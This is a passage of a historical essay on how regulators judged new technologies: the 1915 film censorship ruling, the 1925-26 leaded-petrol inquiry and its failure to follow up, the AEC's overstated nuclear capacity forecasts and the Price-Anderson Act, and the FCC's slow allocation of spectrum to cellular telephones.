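At first, film companies had little legal basis for challenging censorship. In 1925 the Supreme Court accepted in *Gitlow v. New York* that the First Amendment's protections for speech and press bound the states as well as Congress. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) it held that the main purpose of press freedom was to prevent censorship before publication. Those two decisions supplied most of the law that Burstyn needed, but the Mutual ruling stood for another twenty-one years.

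Precedent explains much of that delay. Lower courts had to follow the 1915 ruling whatever they thought of it. When Burstyn's case came before a New York appeals court in 1951, the judges acknowledged strong criticism of the distinction between film and other expression, but said that an intermediate court should not re-examine it. Only the Supreme Court could re-examine it, and only if somebody brought a case. According to Hwang, the first suit after Mutual's to claim free speech for a film came in the 1940s, when the producer Howard Hughes sued the industry's own association.

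The big studios could best afford to challenge censorship but had little reason to. Koppes argues that self-censorship kept order among them by stopping any one studio from gaining an advantage with more daring films. In 1948 the Supreme Court found that the studios had broken antitrust law, which weakened their control of the industry and made room for independents. In the opinion, Justice William O. Douglas also remarked that films, like newspapers and radio, were part of the press protected by the First Amendment. The remark was not needed to decide the case, so it was not binding, and the Court then declined to hear two film censorship cases. The studios' association did not help Burstyn with his case. At the hearing in 1952, when New York's lawyer insisted that the 1915 ruling was still good law, Chief Justice Fred Vinson interrupted him by quoting Douglas's remark.

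### Did the Court misjudge film?

Perhaps the justices of 1915 were applying weak free-speech law rather than misjudging film. Koppes, following the legal historian John Wertheimer, finds it more surprising that Mutual made a free-speech argument than that it lost. Hwang reports no evidence that anyone had ever used such an argument against theatre censorship. The First Amendment did not yet bind the states, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Mutual Film Corp. v. Industrial Commission of Ohio* points out. Even printed political speech had little protection. In 1919 the Court unanimously upheld a conviction over leaflets against the military draft.

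This reading explains the result well. If the justices had foreseen ninety million viewers a week and a newsreel in every theatre, they would probably still have upheld Ohio's law, because they saw film's power as a reason to supervise it. The American Civil Liberties Union, founded to defend free speech, also dismissed films as "mere pictures" for most of the 1920s and changed its mind only when films gained sound.

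It accounts less well for the Court's reasoning. McKenna called freedom of opinion in speech, writing and printing too certain to need discussion, and the text of Ohio's constitution forbade restraint of the press. Ohio did not make newspapers submit their pages to a board. His argument therefore relied on classing film with the circus, which rested on a claim about what film was. Barbas (2012) argues in *How the Movies Became Speech* that changes in free-speech law do not fully explain the reversal either, and that by the 1950s film had taken on more of the press's role, while newspapers and magazines had become more like film. If she is right, McKenna's description was more accurate in 1915 than it was later, although the Mutual Weekly already contradicted part of it.

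He could have upheld the law without that description. In the same opinion he declined to say whether the law covered films shown in churches and schools, because the case did not require an answer. He could have left the question of newsreels open too, with the caution that later courts professed about new technology. Instead he made a general statement about the medium, and the New York court that ruled against Burstyn in 1951 still relied on it, describing films as "entertainment spectacles".

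## Leaded petrol in the United States: the inquiry of 1925 and 1926

The film ruling stood for 37 years partly because nobody below the Supreme Court could reopen it. The American approval of leaded petrol lasted longer, although the scientists who gave it in January 1926 asked the government to keep checking whether it was still justified. The government did not do so, and it took nearly 48 years to order refiners to start removing the lead.

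### A cure for engine knock

A petrol engine gets more work from its fuel when it compresses the mixture of petrol and air more before the spark lights it. In the cars of the early 1920s, higher compression caused knock, an over-rapid burning that wasted energy and could damage the engine. Charles Kettering, president of the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation (a joint venture of General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey), told a Washington conference in May 1925 about the search for a cure. The U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) records the conference word for word.

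Iodine stopped the knock at about 3 per cent of the fuel, and aniline, a coal-tar chemical, at about 2 per cent, but nobody could supply either in the quantities needed. Tetraethyl lead, a liquid lead compound that dissolves in petrol, worked at about one part in 1,300. Kettering said that engines designed for the new fuel could be at least 50 per cent more efficient. At first the burnt lead fouled the spark plugs, so his team added a bromine compound that kept the engine clean by carrying the lead out through the exhaust and into the air.

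Kettering acknowledged that alcohols and benzol, a coal-tar product, also allowed high compression without lead. Frank Howard of Standard Oil said that benzol blends had made up 70 per cent of the motor fuel used in Baltimore in 1923. Kovarik argues in *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead* (1994) that the company chose lead over viable alternatives. But benzol was a cumulative poison, as Howard pointed out, so replacing lead with it would also have raised a health question.

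Leaded petrol went on sale in Dayton, Ohio, on 1 February 1923. A chemist in the Public Health Service had already warned that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets, and an assistant surgeon general wanted the Service to run experiments. The Service had no money for them, so the federal Bureau of Mines tested the fuel on animals instead, at the industry's request.

### The deaths of 1924

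In October 1924 five men died after making tetraethyl lead at Standard Oil's plant at Bayway, New Jersey. The concentrated liquid attacks the brain and can enter the body as a vapour or through the skin. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, said that the victims had died "in a terrible form of insanity". Two men had already died at Dayton, and others died at Du Pont's plant in Deepwater, New Jersey. No government agency kept a list, so Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau, a labour organisation, added up the figures herself and counted 11 deaths and 149 poisonings by May 1925.

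New York City banned leaded petrol. The rest of New York State banned only retail handling of the concentrate, so a driver who legally filled up in Buffalo could be punished in Manhattan. On 5 May 1925 the Ethyl company suspended sales until an inquiry could report. It had sold about 300 million gallons, equal to 2.5 per cent of the petrol that Kettering expected Americans to burn that year.

### Who had to prove what

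Hugh Cumming, the Surgeon General and head of the Public Health Service, opened the conference on 20 May by admitting that no federal law let him restrict the fuel. Henderson observed that the government would have full authority over petrol if it were a food.

Most of the medical speakers thought that factories could make tetraethyl lead reasonably safely, and worried more about exhaust. Joseph Aub, who studied lead poisoning at Harvard, calculated that putting tetraethyl lead in 15 billion gallons of petrol, Kettering's forecast for 1926, would scatter 50,000 tons of lead over the country in a year. His arithmetic was sound, since a gallon at the standard strength contained about three grams of lead. Henderson assumed that little of the lead would stick in the muffler, and estimated that a person in a busy street would inhale about half a milligram in ten hours. He cited an estimate that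 one milligram a day would almost certainly cause poisoning.

Neither side had much direct evidence. The Bureau of Mines had found no ill effects in animals that breathed diluted exhaust, but the dust in its test chamber was 10 per cent lead. Robert Kehoe, a Cincinnati physiologist who looked after the Ethyl company's workers, had painted leaded petrol on guinea pigs. He found as much lead in the untreated animals as in the treated ones, because dust from old containers had contaminated the room. Detroit's health department had interviewed 170 men who handled the fuel or the concentrate and found nothing worse than temporary burning and skin blotches. Health officers in Ohio's cities knew of no illness that the fuel had caused. Henderson replied that 999 out of 1,000 ordinary doctors would fail to recognise poisoning from inhaled lead.

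With so little evidence, it mattered who had to supply the proof. Howard called tetraethyl lead an "apparent gift of God" that would save petroleum, and said that only proof of harm could justify giving it up. Kehoe promised that the company would stop selling the fuel at once if anyone showed an actual hazard. Aub wanted proof that the exhaust was not poisonous before sales resumed. Alice Hamilton, Harvard's specialist in industrial disease, said that lead was a slow, cumulative poison and that she knew of no lead trade that anyone had made entirely safe. She argued that the controls possible in a factory could not be applied to drivers and garages across the whole country. She asked the chemists to find a substitute, as British chemists had done during the war when a solvent in aircraft varnish killed 12 workers.

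Francis Patterson, Pennsylvania's head of industrial hygiene, raised the best objection to halting production and sales. He asked where the clinical data would come from if nobody made or sold the fuel. Henderson answered that researchers could supply some garages with it for an experiment while public sales stayed suspended. That would have shown whether the fuel harmed garage workers, but no small trial could have reproduced the air of a city where every car burned leaded petrol.

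The first draft of the conference's resolution called for distribution to stop until a committee had reported. Company representatives objected to being ordered to do what they were already doing voluntarily, and the final text instead called their decision to stop wise. It also asked for a committee of seven experts, paid "exclusively out of public funds", to report by January if possible.

### The study of 252 men

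The committee had about seven months, so a new experiment would have given it only a few months of exposure to study. Instead, it sent a team under James Leake, a Public Health Service surgeon, to Dayton and Cincinnati, where some businesses had used leaded petrol for about two years and still had supplies of it. *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926), the Service's bulletin on the inquiry, contains the full results.

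Leake's team examined 252 men in October and November 1925. They measured the lead in the men's faeces and looked for stippled red blood cells, which contain dark grains and are an early sign that the body has absorbed lead. They also took medical histories and tested blood pressure, vision and forearm strength, which lead can reduce. Each man received a random number, and only the doctor who took his work history knew what he had been exposed to. Technicians examined a blood slide for 90 minutes before calling it negative.

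| Men examined | Number | Share with definite stippling |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers using ordinary petrol | 36 | 12% |
| Drivers using leaded petrol | 77 | 12% |
| Garage and petrol workers, ordinary petrol | 21 | Higher than among drivers |
| Garage and petrol workers, leaded petrol | 57 | Higher again |
| Factory workers exposed to lead dust | 61 | Over 90% |

The factory workers served as a check on the methods. The doctors found 14 cases of lead poisoning among them from the clinical examination alone, and none among the other men. The two sets of drivers had almost the same amount of lead in their faeces. Garage workers who handled leaded petrol had somewhat more lead than those who did not, and the committee thought that the men who handled it were beginning to store lead in their bodies.

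On 17 January 1926 the committee concluded that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol of the strength it had studied, provided that proper regulations controlled its sale and use. It warned that this conclusion might change, because it had examined few people for a short time and widespread use might create very different conditions. Even slight storage of lead in the body might eventually cause poisoning in susceptible people, or "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character". The committee said the research "must not be allowed to lapse" and urged the government to ask Congress for money to continue it under the Surgeon General.

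### Why the study could not find slow harm

The comparison between drivers could show the effect of using leaded petrol in a man's own vehicle, but not the effect of everybody else's exhaust, because both sets of drivers worked in Dayton and breathed the same street air. That air also contained little leaded exhaust. Leaded fuel had never made up more than 5 per cent of the petrol sold in Dayton or Cincinnati, so universal use would have put about twenty times as much lead into the air, even with no growth in traffic. Many motorists were also using fuel with less than the maximum amount of lead, since samples from Cincinnati filling stations contained only about 30 to 56 per cent of that amount.

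The study included only working adult men, so its findings do not cover children, pregnant women or anyone who had already left a job through illness. Lead builds up in bone, so two years was a short time in which to look for harm.

The sample was also small. The team found no poisoning among 134 men exposed to leaded petrol. When researchers find no cases among *n* people, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, which here means up to 2.2 per cent. In a country of about 115 million people, that would be 2.5 million cases. This figure shows how large a harm the study could have missed. It is not a prediction, because these men probably had more contact with the fuel than most people did in 1925.

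A small shift in intelligence or heart disease across a whole population was even harder to detect. Nobody was looking for one, and the instruments were poor. According to *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood*, a study of urban lead, the ability to measure suitably small quantities of lead became widely available only in the late 1960s and early 1970s.

### Approval without follow-up

Sales resumed in 1926. The Public Health Service drafted regulations for the states to adopt. These capped the lead content, required warning signs at pumps and set out medical checks for workers. The Service wanted regular examinations of at least 40 men who mixed the concentrate into petrol, and the distributor would choose them with the Service's advice. No rule required anyone to measure lead in street air or in the general public, although the committee had warned about the public.

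The next federal review came when the industry wanted to raise the maximum dose from three to four cubic centimetres per gallon. The U.S. Public Health Service's *Report Surgeon General's Ad Hoc Committee on Tetraethyl Lead* (1959) shows how far the government had come to depend on the companies, which presented the technical case for the increase and supplied a memorandum on its health effects. The committee called it regrettable that the Service had not carried out the investigations recommended in 1926, but it did not oppose the increase.

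The companies had paid for most of the research in the meantime. Much of it came from Kehoe's laboratory, named after Kettering, at the University of Cincinnati. As an emeritus professor, Kehoe still defended the safety of leaded petrol in *Statement Concerning the Hygienic Aspects of Lead in the Human Environment*. Kovarik (2005) writes in *Ethyl*, a history of the controversy, that as the fuel became more profitable, the industry financed scientists willing to support it.

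Kehoe's position rested partly on a finding that his critics had wrongly dismissed. In 1925 he reported lead in the excreta of men from Columbus, Ohio, where nobody had sold leaded petrol. Aub and others insisted that people without exposure had none, but government chemists then found small amounts in ten laboratory workers in Washington. Kehoe was right that lead was common, but that did not prove the level was safe. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that typical Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead. If he was right, Kehoe's "normal" people were contaminated, and comparing others with them would hide much of the harm.

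In practice, the burden of proof fell on anyone who wanted to remove the lead. Kehoe had promised in 1925 that the company would withdraw the fuel if someone demonstrated a hazard, but the promise meant little because the company paid for most of the research that might have found one.

The committee soundly forecast that leaded petrol appeared safe under the conditions it had studied but that wider use might change the answer. Its mistake was to give permanent approval without requiring follow-up. Sales could grow whether or not Congress paid for more research, and nobody had to report again by a set date or once sales reached a set volume. If the approval had expired after five years, or once leaded fuel passed a quarter of the market, the companies would have had a reason to want the public study done.

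A study in 1935 would probably not have detected a loss of intelligence. But the methods of 1925 could already detect extra lead in garage workers, so they could have shown whether ordinary people were storing more lead in their bodies as sales of leaded petrol grew.

This was a missed warning, although nobody in 1925 predicted the specific harm to children that researchers later found. Doctors had long known that lead was a cumulative poison. A month before the conference, Henderson predicted in a speech that poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use" before the public and government noticed, as *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* recounts. According to Kovarik, 90 per cent of American petrol contained lead between 1930 and 1976.

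### The phase-down and the harm

The legal burden of proof shifted before the evidence was strong. On 23 February 1972 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to cut the lead in petrol on health grounds. It interpreted the Clean Air Act as allowing prudent action without irrefutable evidence of harm. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead from Gasoline*, a first-hand account, reports that few scientists would support the proposal publicly. The agency relied mainly on signs that lead disrupted haemoglobin production above 40 micrograms per decilitre of blood, which it treated as an early step towards nerve damage.

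The EPA issued its phase-down rule in December 1973, and a divided federal appeals court upheld it in 1976. Health evidence was only one reason for the move away from lead. New cars needed catalytic converters, which lead ruined, to meet limits on other pollutants, so the agency separately required filling stations to offer unleaded petrol. By then refiners were adding roughly 200,000 tons of lead a year, four times Aub's figure. The EPA cut the limit to 0.1 grams per gallon from 1986, and Congress banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021.

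The early phase-down provided the large comparison that the 1925 study lacked. Between 1976 and 1980 the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37 per cent, from 14.6 to 9.2 micrograms per decilitre, while the lead used in petrol fell by about half. Other sources of lead were declining too, but the close match in timing suggests that petrol had been a major source.

McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated that childhood lead exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or 2.6 points each on average. They combined national blood tests with published estimates of how much IQ falls as blood lead rises. The tests began in 1976, so the researchers inferred blood lead for earlier years from sales of leaded petrol. Their total also includes harm from lead in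 paint, pipes and other sources.

Estimates of deaths are less certain. When the United Nations Environment Programme announced the end of leaded petrol for cars in 2021, it said that the change would prevent more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year, an estimate that relies on extrapolation between countries. *Global health burden and cost of lead exposure in children and adults* (Larsen and Sánchez-Triana, 2023) attributed 5.5 million deaths from heart and circulatory disease in 2019 to lead from all sources, with a range of 2.3 to 8.3 million. The Global Burden of Disease study had estimated about 900,000 deaths from lead that year, but it counted only the harm lead does by raising blood pressure, whereas the 2023 paper included other ways lead may damage the heart. Neither study separates out the deaths due to petrol.

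## Nuclear power in the United States: the forecasts of 1954 to 1974

The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which had to promote nuclear power as well as license it, overestimated how important it would become, whereas Parliament had underestimated electricity in 1882. In February 1974 the AEC forecast that American reactors would have a capacity of at least 850 gigawatts in 2000, where one gigawatt is about the output of a large reactor. The actual capacity that year was about 98 gigawatts.

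### Promoter and regulator

A 1946 law gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) a monopoly on nuclear technology, which it used mainly for weapons. President Eisenhower wanted private companies to build power stations, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let them own reactors under licence from the AEC. *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986), an official history, describes how the Commission then tried to create an industry. It adapted a cancelled aircraft-carrier reactor into the first full-scale plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania. It also invited companies to build demonstration reactors, lent them the fuel, opened its laboratories to them and helped with development costs. The same commissioners also decided whether the plants were safe enough to license.

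In the 1950s nearly all the political pressure was to develop nuclear power faster. Democrats accused Eisenhower of falling behind the Soviet Union, and in 1956 they proposed a bill ordering the AEC to build six large plants. It passed the Senate but failed in the House by twelve votes. Critics paid more attention to the AEC's conflict of interest after 1960. The conflict lasted twenty years, until Congress abolished the agency in October 1974 and gave its licensing work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its research to a separate body.

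### "Too cheap to meter"

On 16 September 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), told a meeting of science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". In the same passage he expected longer lives and an end to famine.

People still dispute which source of energy Strauss meant. His son and a biographer said he meant fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei, which the AEC was then studying in secret. Others think he meant fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei, which powers every commercial reactor. Work on the Shippingport fission reactor had begun ten days before he made the prediction, and he repeated the prediction on television when a reporter asked him about commercial atomic power.

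Whichever he meant, the speech is a poor guide to what officials expected. As Holl and colleagues report, the government's 1953 policy aimed only at "economically competitive" nuclear power, and Shippingport had no chance of achieving even that. The AEC's capacity forecasts are a better test because they contain numbers and dates.

### The capacity forecasts

In March 1962 President Kennedy asked the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) for a "new and hard look" at nuclear power. The AEC responded with *Civilian Nuclear Power* (1962). Its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, told Kennedy that reactors were on the threshold of competing by 1968 wherever other fuel was expensive. The AEC expected 40 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 1980. It doubled that forecast in a supplement early in 1967 and raised it again in May. It published its last major forecast, *Nuclear power growth, 1974-2000*, in 1974.

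| Forecast | Capacity in 1980 (gigawatts) | Capacity in 2000 (gigawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 report | 40 | No figure here, but up to two-thirds of all electricity |
| 1967, as revised in May | 150 (range 120 to 170) | – |
| 1974 report | 102 | 850 to 1,400 |
| Actual | About 55 | About 98, supplying a fifth of all electricity |

The 1967 range comes from *Resources*, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, and the 1974 figure for 1980 comes from a table by the IAEA, the international nuclear agency. The actual figure for 1980 is calculated from *Nuclear Power Choices and the Future* (McPeak, 1981), which reviewed thirteen forecasts made by government bodies, industry and others between 1964 and 1975. Taken together, these forecasters predicted 119 gigawatts, 64 too many, so the AEC was one of many that overestimated.

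The earliest forecast of nuclear capacity in 1980, made in 1962, was the closest, at about a quarter too low. Its figure for 1970 was also close, at 5 gigawatts compared with the 5.8 that utilities had. The May 1967 forecast for 1980 was 2.7 times the actual capacity. Even in 1974, when many of the plants due by 1980 were already under construction, the AEC's forecast for 1980 was nearly double the actual capacity.

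That success was partly luck. The Commission's forecast of a two-thirds share for 2000, which it called optimistic, was more than three times the actual share. The Commission also thought that breeder reactors, which make more fuel than they consume, would be essential to future supply, but Congress stopped funding the main American demonstration breeder in 1983. The 1962 report overestimated nuclear power's long-term importance too, but the error was not yet visible in 1980.

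### Why the forecasts rose

The AEC raised its forecasts because utilities were ordering reactors. In December 1963 a New Jersey company bought a 515-megawatt plant at Oyster Creek from General Electric without a government subsidy. Under this "turnkey" contract, General Electric built the whole station for a price that could rise only with inflation. Utilities bought eight more plants on these terms and then began ordering without fixed prices. They announced plans for 5.5 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in 1965 and more than 17 in the first nine months of 1966, according to *Resources*.

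These orders were a poor guide to the real cost of a reactor. General Electric admitted in its annual report for 1966 that its early commitments were still affecting its earnings, and it had already stopped offering turnkey contracts. Utilities had taken its prices as evidence that reactors were cheap, and the AEC took the utilities' orders as evidence of demand. Parliament had made much the same mistake about the rush of electricity companies in 1882.

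By 1967, utilities were ordering reactors of 800 to 1,100 megawatts, while the largest in operation produced 255 megawatts. Designers were extrapolating both cost and safety from much smaller reactors.

Some of the cost problems were visible at the time. In 1966 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, estimated that nuclear electricity would cost 2.40 mills per kilowatt-hour and electricity from coal 2.90 (a mill is a tenth of a cent). A year later it had raised its nuclear estimate by 15 per cent and called the choice "about a standoff". *Resources* warned that there was too little experience to confirm the projected costs. It also reported that a Soviet deputy prime minister had said his country would build no more nuclear stations because they could not compete.

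The AEC's forecast for 1980 peaked at about 150 gigawatts in 1970 and 1971, then fell as projects ran late. But the AEC was less cautious in its forecasts for later decades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Energy Center Site Survey-1975* (1976) sets out the assumptions behind the 1974 forecast. The lowest case was still 850 gigawatts in 2000, even though it assumed that late equipment, strikes and regulatory problems would continue. The highest case assumed that builders could finish a plant in about six years. The Arab oil embargo of 1973 made nuclear power look more necessary, which helps explain why officials stayed so hopeful.

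In March 1975 the agency that had taken over the AEC's research cut the lowest estimate of nuclear capacity in 2000 to 625 gigawatts, still more than six times the actual figure. Two scenarios from a Ford Foundation project were lower, with 81 gigawatts in 1985, almost exactly the actual capacity that year. They described what would happen if Americans chose to limit energy use or protect the environment, so they were not competing forecasts, but they show that analysts could imagine a small nuclear industry.

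### The Price-Anderson Act

Manufacturers did not want to build large reactors if one accident could bankrupt them. The Price-Anderson Act, which Eisenhower signed in September 1957, required each operator to buy as much insurance as private companies would sell, which was about $60 million at the time. The government would cover a further $500 million, and the act limited the industry's total liability for an accident to the combined $560 million.

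Congress limited the scheme to ten years because it expected that by 1967 insurers would have enough experience of reactors to price the risk, and that the industry could then manage without special protection. In passing the Act, Congress therefore forecast both that accidents would be rare and that a decade would be long enough to estimate their frequency.

The second part was never realistic. In October 1967 the country had only 16 operable nuclear plants, most of them small. By the rule used earlier for the 134 men in the leaded-petrol study, a hundred reactor-years without an accident would be consistent with an accident rate as high as 3 per cent a year per reactor. The experts the AEC consulted were debating rates of 1 in 100,000 or less, which no insurer could have checked from ten years of operation.

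Congress extended the Price-Anderson Act in 1965, 1975, 1988, 2003 and 2005. In March 2024 it added another forty years, so the temporary measure from 1957 will now last until the end of 2065. An expiry date forces legislators to vote, but it doesn't ensure that they will have the evidence they were waiting for by then, which is also a problem for temporary AI laws.

Congress made some corrections when it renewed the Price-Anderson Act. In 1975 it required reactor owners to share the cost of any large accident, and by 1982 their contributions had replaced the government's $500 million. Owners and insurers together would now pay up to about $16 billion. Congress had correctly predicted that the industry could take over the government's share, although this took 25 years instead of ten. It had also expected companies to accept unlimited liability soon, which they did not.

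### Two accident studies and Three Mile Island

While Congress was considering the bill, Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated the effects of a severe reactor accident for the AEC. Its March 1957 study, WASH-740, assumed a reactor about 30 miles from a large city. In the worst case, half of the radioactive fission products escaped into the air and the weather carried them towards people. WASH-740 estimated that this would cause 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage, more than twelve times the liability cap.

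WASH-740, the Atomic Energy Commission's 1957 study of reactor accidents, had no firm basis for estimating how likely a major accident was. The experts consulted for it put the chance of a major release at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion per reactor per year. Multiplying the study's worst-case damage of $7 billion by those odds gives an average loss of between $7 and $70,000 a year for each reactor. A company could believe that the risk was tiny and still refuse to build, because a firm that had the accident would face the full loss. Congress could therefore justify the Price-Anderson Act's cap on liability without thinking reactors dangerous, but it had to accept that victims of the worst accident might go largely uncompensated.

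Brookhaven repeated its 1957 study in 1964 and 1965 for the larger reactors that utilities were starting to order, and found that the worst accident would do more damage. The AEC told Congress that the damage could be greater than in the 1957 study, but it did not release the working papers until 1973. The AEC was also promoting nuclear power, which gave it an obvious reason to withhold them.

The second major study, WASH-1400, tried to calculate the probability of a serious reactor accident. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led about 60 scientists and engineers, who published a draft in August 1974 and a final version in October 1975. They used fault-tree analysis, which starts from a failure and works backwards through the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. Suppose a pump and its backup each fail once in 100 attempts. If the failures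 are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 attempts. If one flood or one confused operator can disable both, the true figure may be close to 1 in 100. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the analysts have found such shared causes.

Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The team expected most meltdowns to do limited harm outside the plant, and expected what Holl and colleagues call the "maximum credible" accident once in ten million operating years. Critics thought the AEC's wish to play down the danger had influenced the work. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary, after a review panel found the team had greatly understated its uncertainty.

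On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The Wilson Quarterly (1985) reported that perhaps a third of the core had melted, and later inspections found that about half had. By the time of the accident, American commercial reactors had run for roughly 400 reactor-years. At Rasmussen's rate, the chance of a meltdown in that time was about 2 per cent. The accident suggests that his estimate was too low, though a single accident cannot establish the true rate.

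The accident at Three Mile Island also supported part of Rasmussen's work. His team had found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk than the sudden break of a large pipe, which regulators had concentrated on. The consequences were also far milder than the worst cases in either study. The containment building held most of the radioactive material, and people nearby received a smaller dose on average than a chest X-ray gives. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within the cap. The accident was therefore evidence that meltdowns were more likely than Rasmussen thought, but also that one could happen without causing a public catastrophe.

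### Why utilities stopped building

The accident at Three Mile Island came too late to explain most of the shortfall. Utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors by January 1977. The GAO, Congress's audit agency, found that even before the accident the government's expectations implied only 340 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, less than half of the AEC's lowest forecast.

Nuclear power fell short of the forecasts in large part because demand for electricity grew more slowly. Electricity use had doubled about every ten years since 1900. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the summer peak in demand rose by 8.8 per cent in 1973 but by only 0.6 per cent in 1974. Utilities also cancelled coal plants, which a problem specific to reactors would not explain.

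Overestimated demand explains only part of the error in the AEC's nuclear forecast. The AEC's lowest case corresponded to growth in electricity use of around 6 per cent a year, or about a 4.5-fold increase between 1974 and 2000. Actual use roughly doubled. By this rough calculation, the demand forecast was a little over twice the actual figure, while the forecast of nuclear capacity was almost nine times the actual figure. The remaining factor of about four arose because nuclear power had a much smaller share of the market than the AEC expected.

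Construction costs are the best explanation for that smaller share. The AEC's own studies found that a large plant started in 1973 cost three times as much to build as one started in 1967. Coal plant costs rose just as much, but delays add more to the cost of a nuclear plant because most of its lifetime cost is construction and little is fuel. Over the same period the expected length of a nuclear project grew from five years to nine. If a company spends evenly over the project and borrows at 10 per cent, the longer schedule alone raises the final cost by about a fifth.

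Regulation caused some of that delay. In July 1971 a court ruled in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland that the AEC had to consider all of a plant's environmental effects, not only radiation, and a backlog of licence applications built up. Hearings on emergency cooling then lasted eighteen months. These stricter rules are a weak defence of the AEC's forecast, because they were a foreseeable result of the boom it expected to continue. Companies had scaled up their reactors faster than anyone could gain experience with them, and tests in 1971 had suggested that the cooling systems might not work as designed.

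Public opposition worked mainly through such hearings and lawsuits. Opponents usually lost at the ballot box. In June 1976, Californians voted two to one against a measure that would have halted nuclear construction, and several other states voted the same way that year. France, where one state-owned utility built reactors to standard designs, got about three-quarters of its electricity from them by 2000. Reactors could therefore become as important as the AEC had imagined, but under institutions the United States did not have.

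The forecasts still look too high despite the current revival. A Georgia utility had planned four reactors at its Vogtle site and cancelled the third and fourth in the 1970s. New Units 3 and 4 opened there in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice their original budget. In May 2025 President Trump set a goal of 400 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2050, which is less than half the capacity projected for 2000 in the AEC's most cautious case.

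## Mobile telephones and the Federal Communications Commission: 1947 to 1983

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which allots radio frequencies in the United States, greatly underestimated mobile telephones, as did most of the telephone industry. The Atomic Energy Commission made the opposite mistake with reactors. AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephones, asked for frequencies for a cellular system in 1947, but the first US commercial service did not open until 13 October 1983, in Chicago.

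### How cells reuse frequencies

AT&T's first mobile telephones, introduced in 1946, relied on one powerful transmitter for a whole city, so every call tied up a radio channel citywide. In *The Early History of Cellular Telephone*, a memoir of his work at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, Engel recalls that Manhattan had only three channels in the main band because nearby towns needed the others. A cellular system divides the city into small areas, or cells, each with its own low-power transmitter, so cells a few miles apart can use the same channel for different calls. When a car crosses into another cell, a computer-controlled switch moves the call to a new transmitter and channel. If a cell becomes crowded, the operator splits it into smaller ones so that the same frequencies can carry more calls.

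Neighbouring cells still need different channels. Bell Laboratories planned to divide the channels among the seven cells in each group, so with 800 channels each cell would have about 114. The twelve channels that telephone companies had in a second band would have given each cell one or two. Each channel uses 40 kilohertz in each direction, so 800 channels occupy 64 megahertz (MHz), as much as ten or eleven television stations. Only the FCC could provide that much spectrum.

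### Television first

In 1945 FCC Commissioner Jett predicted in the *Saturday Evening Post* that millions of citizens would soon be using "handie-talkies". Two years later the FCC turned AT&T down, preferring services that were not "in the nature of convenience or luxury", according to Reason's *We Could Have Had Cellphones Four Decades Earlier*, a critical history. By 1949 all mobile radio had 4.7 per cent of the relevant frequencies, compared with 59.2 per cent for broadcast television.

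When the FCC refused AT&T the frequencies, it assumed that few people would want a telephone in the car and that the rest would hardly miss it. It also assumed that television stations would fill the channels set aside for them, and this was the first forecast to prove wrong. In 1952 the FCC planned for 2,002 television stations, but ten years later only 603 were on the air. Much of the empty space was in the ultra-high-frequency (UHF) band, channels 14 to 83, which included frequencies that AT&T had wanted.

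AT&T asked again in 1958. Davis writes in *Cellular Mobile Telephone Services*, a case study of the industry, that the FCC weighed mobile radio against television that year and chose television. According to *Reason*, AT&T got no response for ten years. In 1968 the FCC acknowledged that broadcasters were barely using the UHF band and opened an inquiry, Docket 18262, into giving channels 70 to 83 to mobile radio.

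About 62,000 Americans then subscribed to a mobile telephone service. The FCC had restricted the service because it expected few users, and the resulting shortage of channels held down subscriptions, which made demand look weak. As late as 1976, AT&T's network in New York could serve only 545 customers, and others waited years for a place.

### The forecast of 1974

In May 1970 the FCC set aside 64 MHz for cellular telephones, and in December 1971 AT&T submitted its design. In August 1973, however, a White House office advised the FCC that demand had "not been sufficiently demonstrated". It recommended giving the telephone companies 14 MHz at first and holding a large reserve to release as customers appeared. The Office of Telecommunications Policy's *Briefing Book on Land Mobile Radio and Class E Citizens Band* contains both this advice and the FCC's order of May 1974.

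In that order the FCC cut the cellular block to 40 MHz. It calculated that one system of that size could serve about 105,000 telephone subscribers and as many users of dispatch radio, which taxi and delivery fleets use. It expected this to satisfy demand for mobile telephones in the largest cities until 1990. The commissioners admitted that the forecast could prove wrong if the mobile telephone developed "into a consumer item", but they saw no sign of that in the marketing studies they had received. As a precaution they kept 20 MHz in reserve close to the cellular block.

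The FCC had identified the right uncertainty, and holding spectrum in reserve was a sensible response. By the time networks in Los Angeles and New York ran short of capacity in the late 1980s, the FCC had allocated another 10 MHz, in 1986, without taking it from other users.

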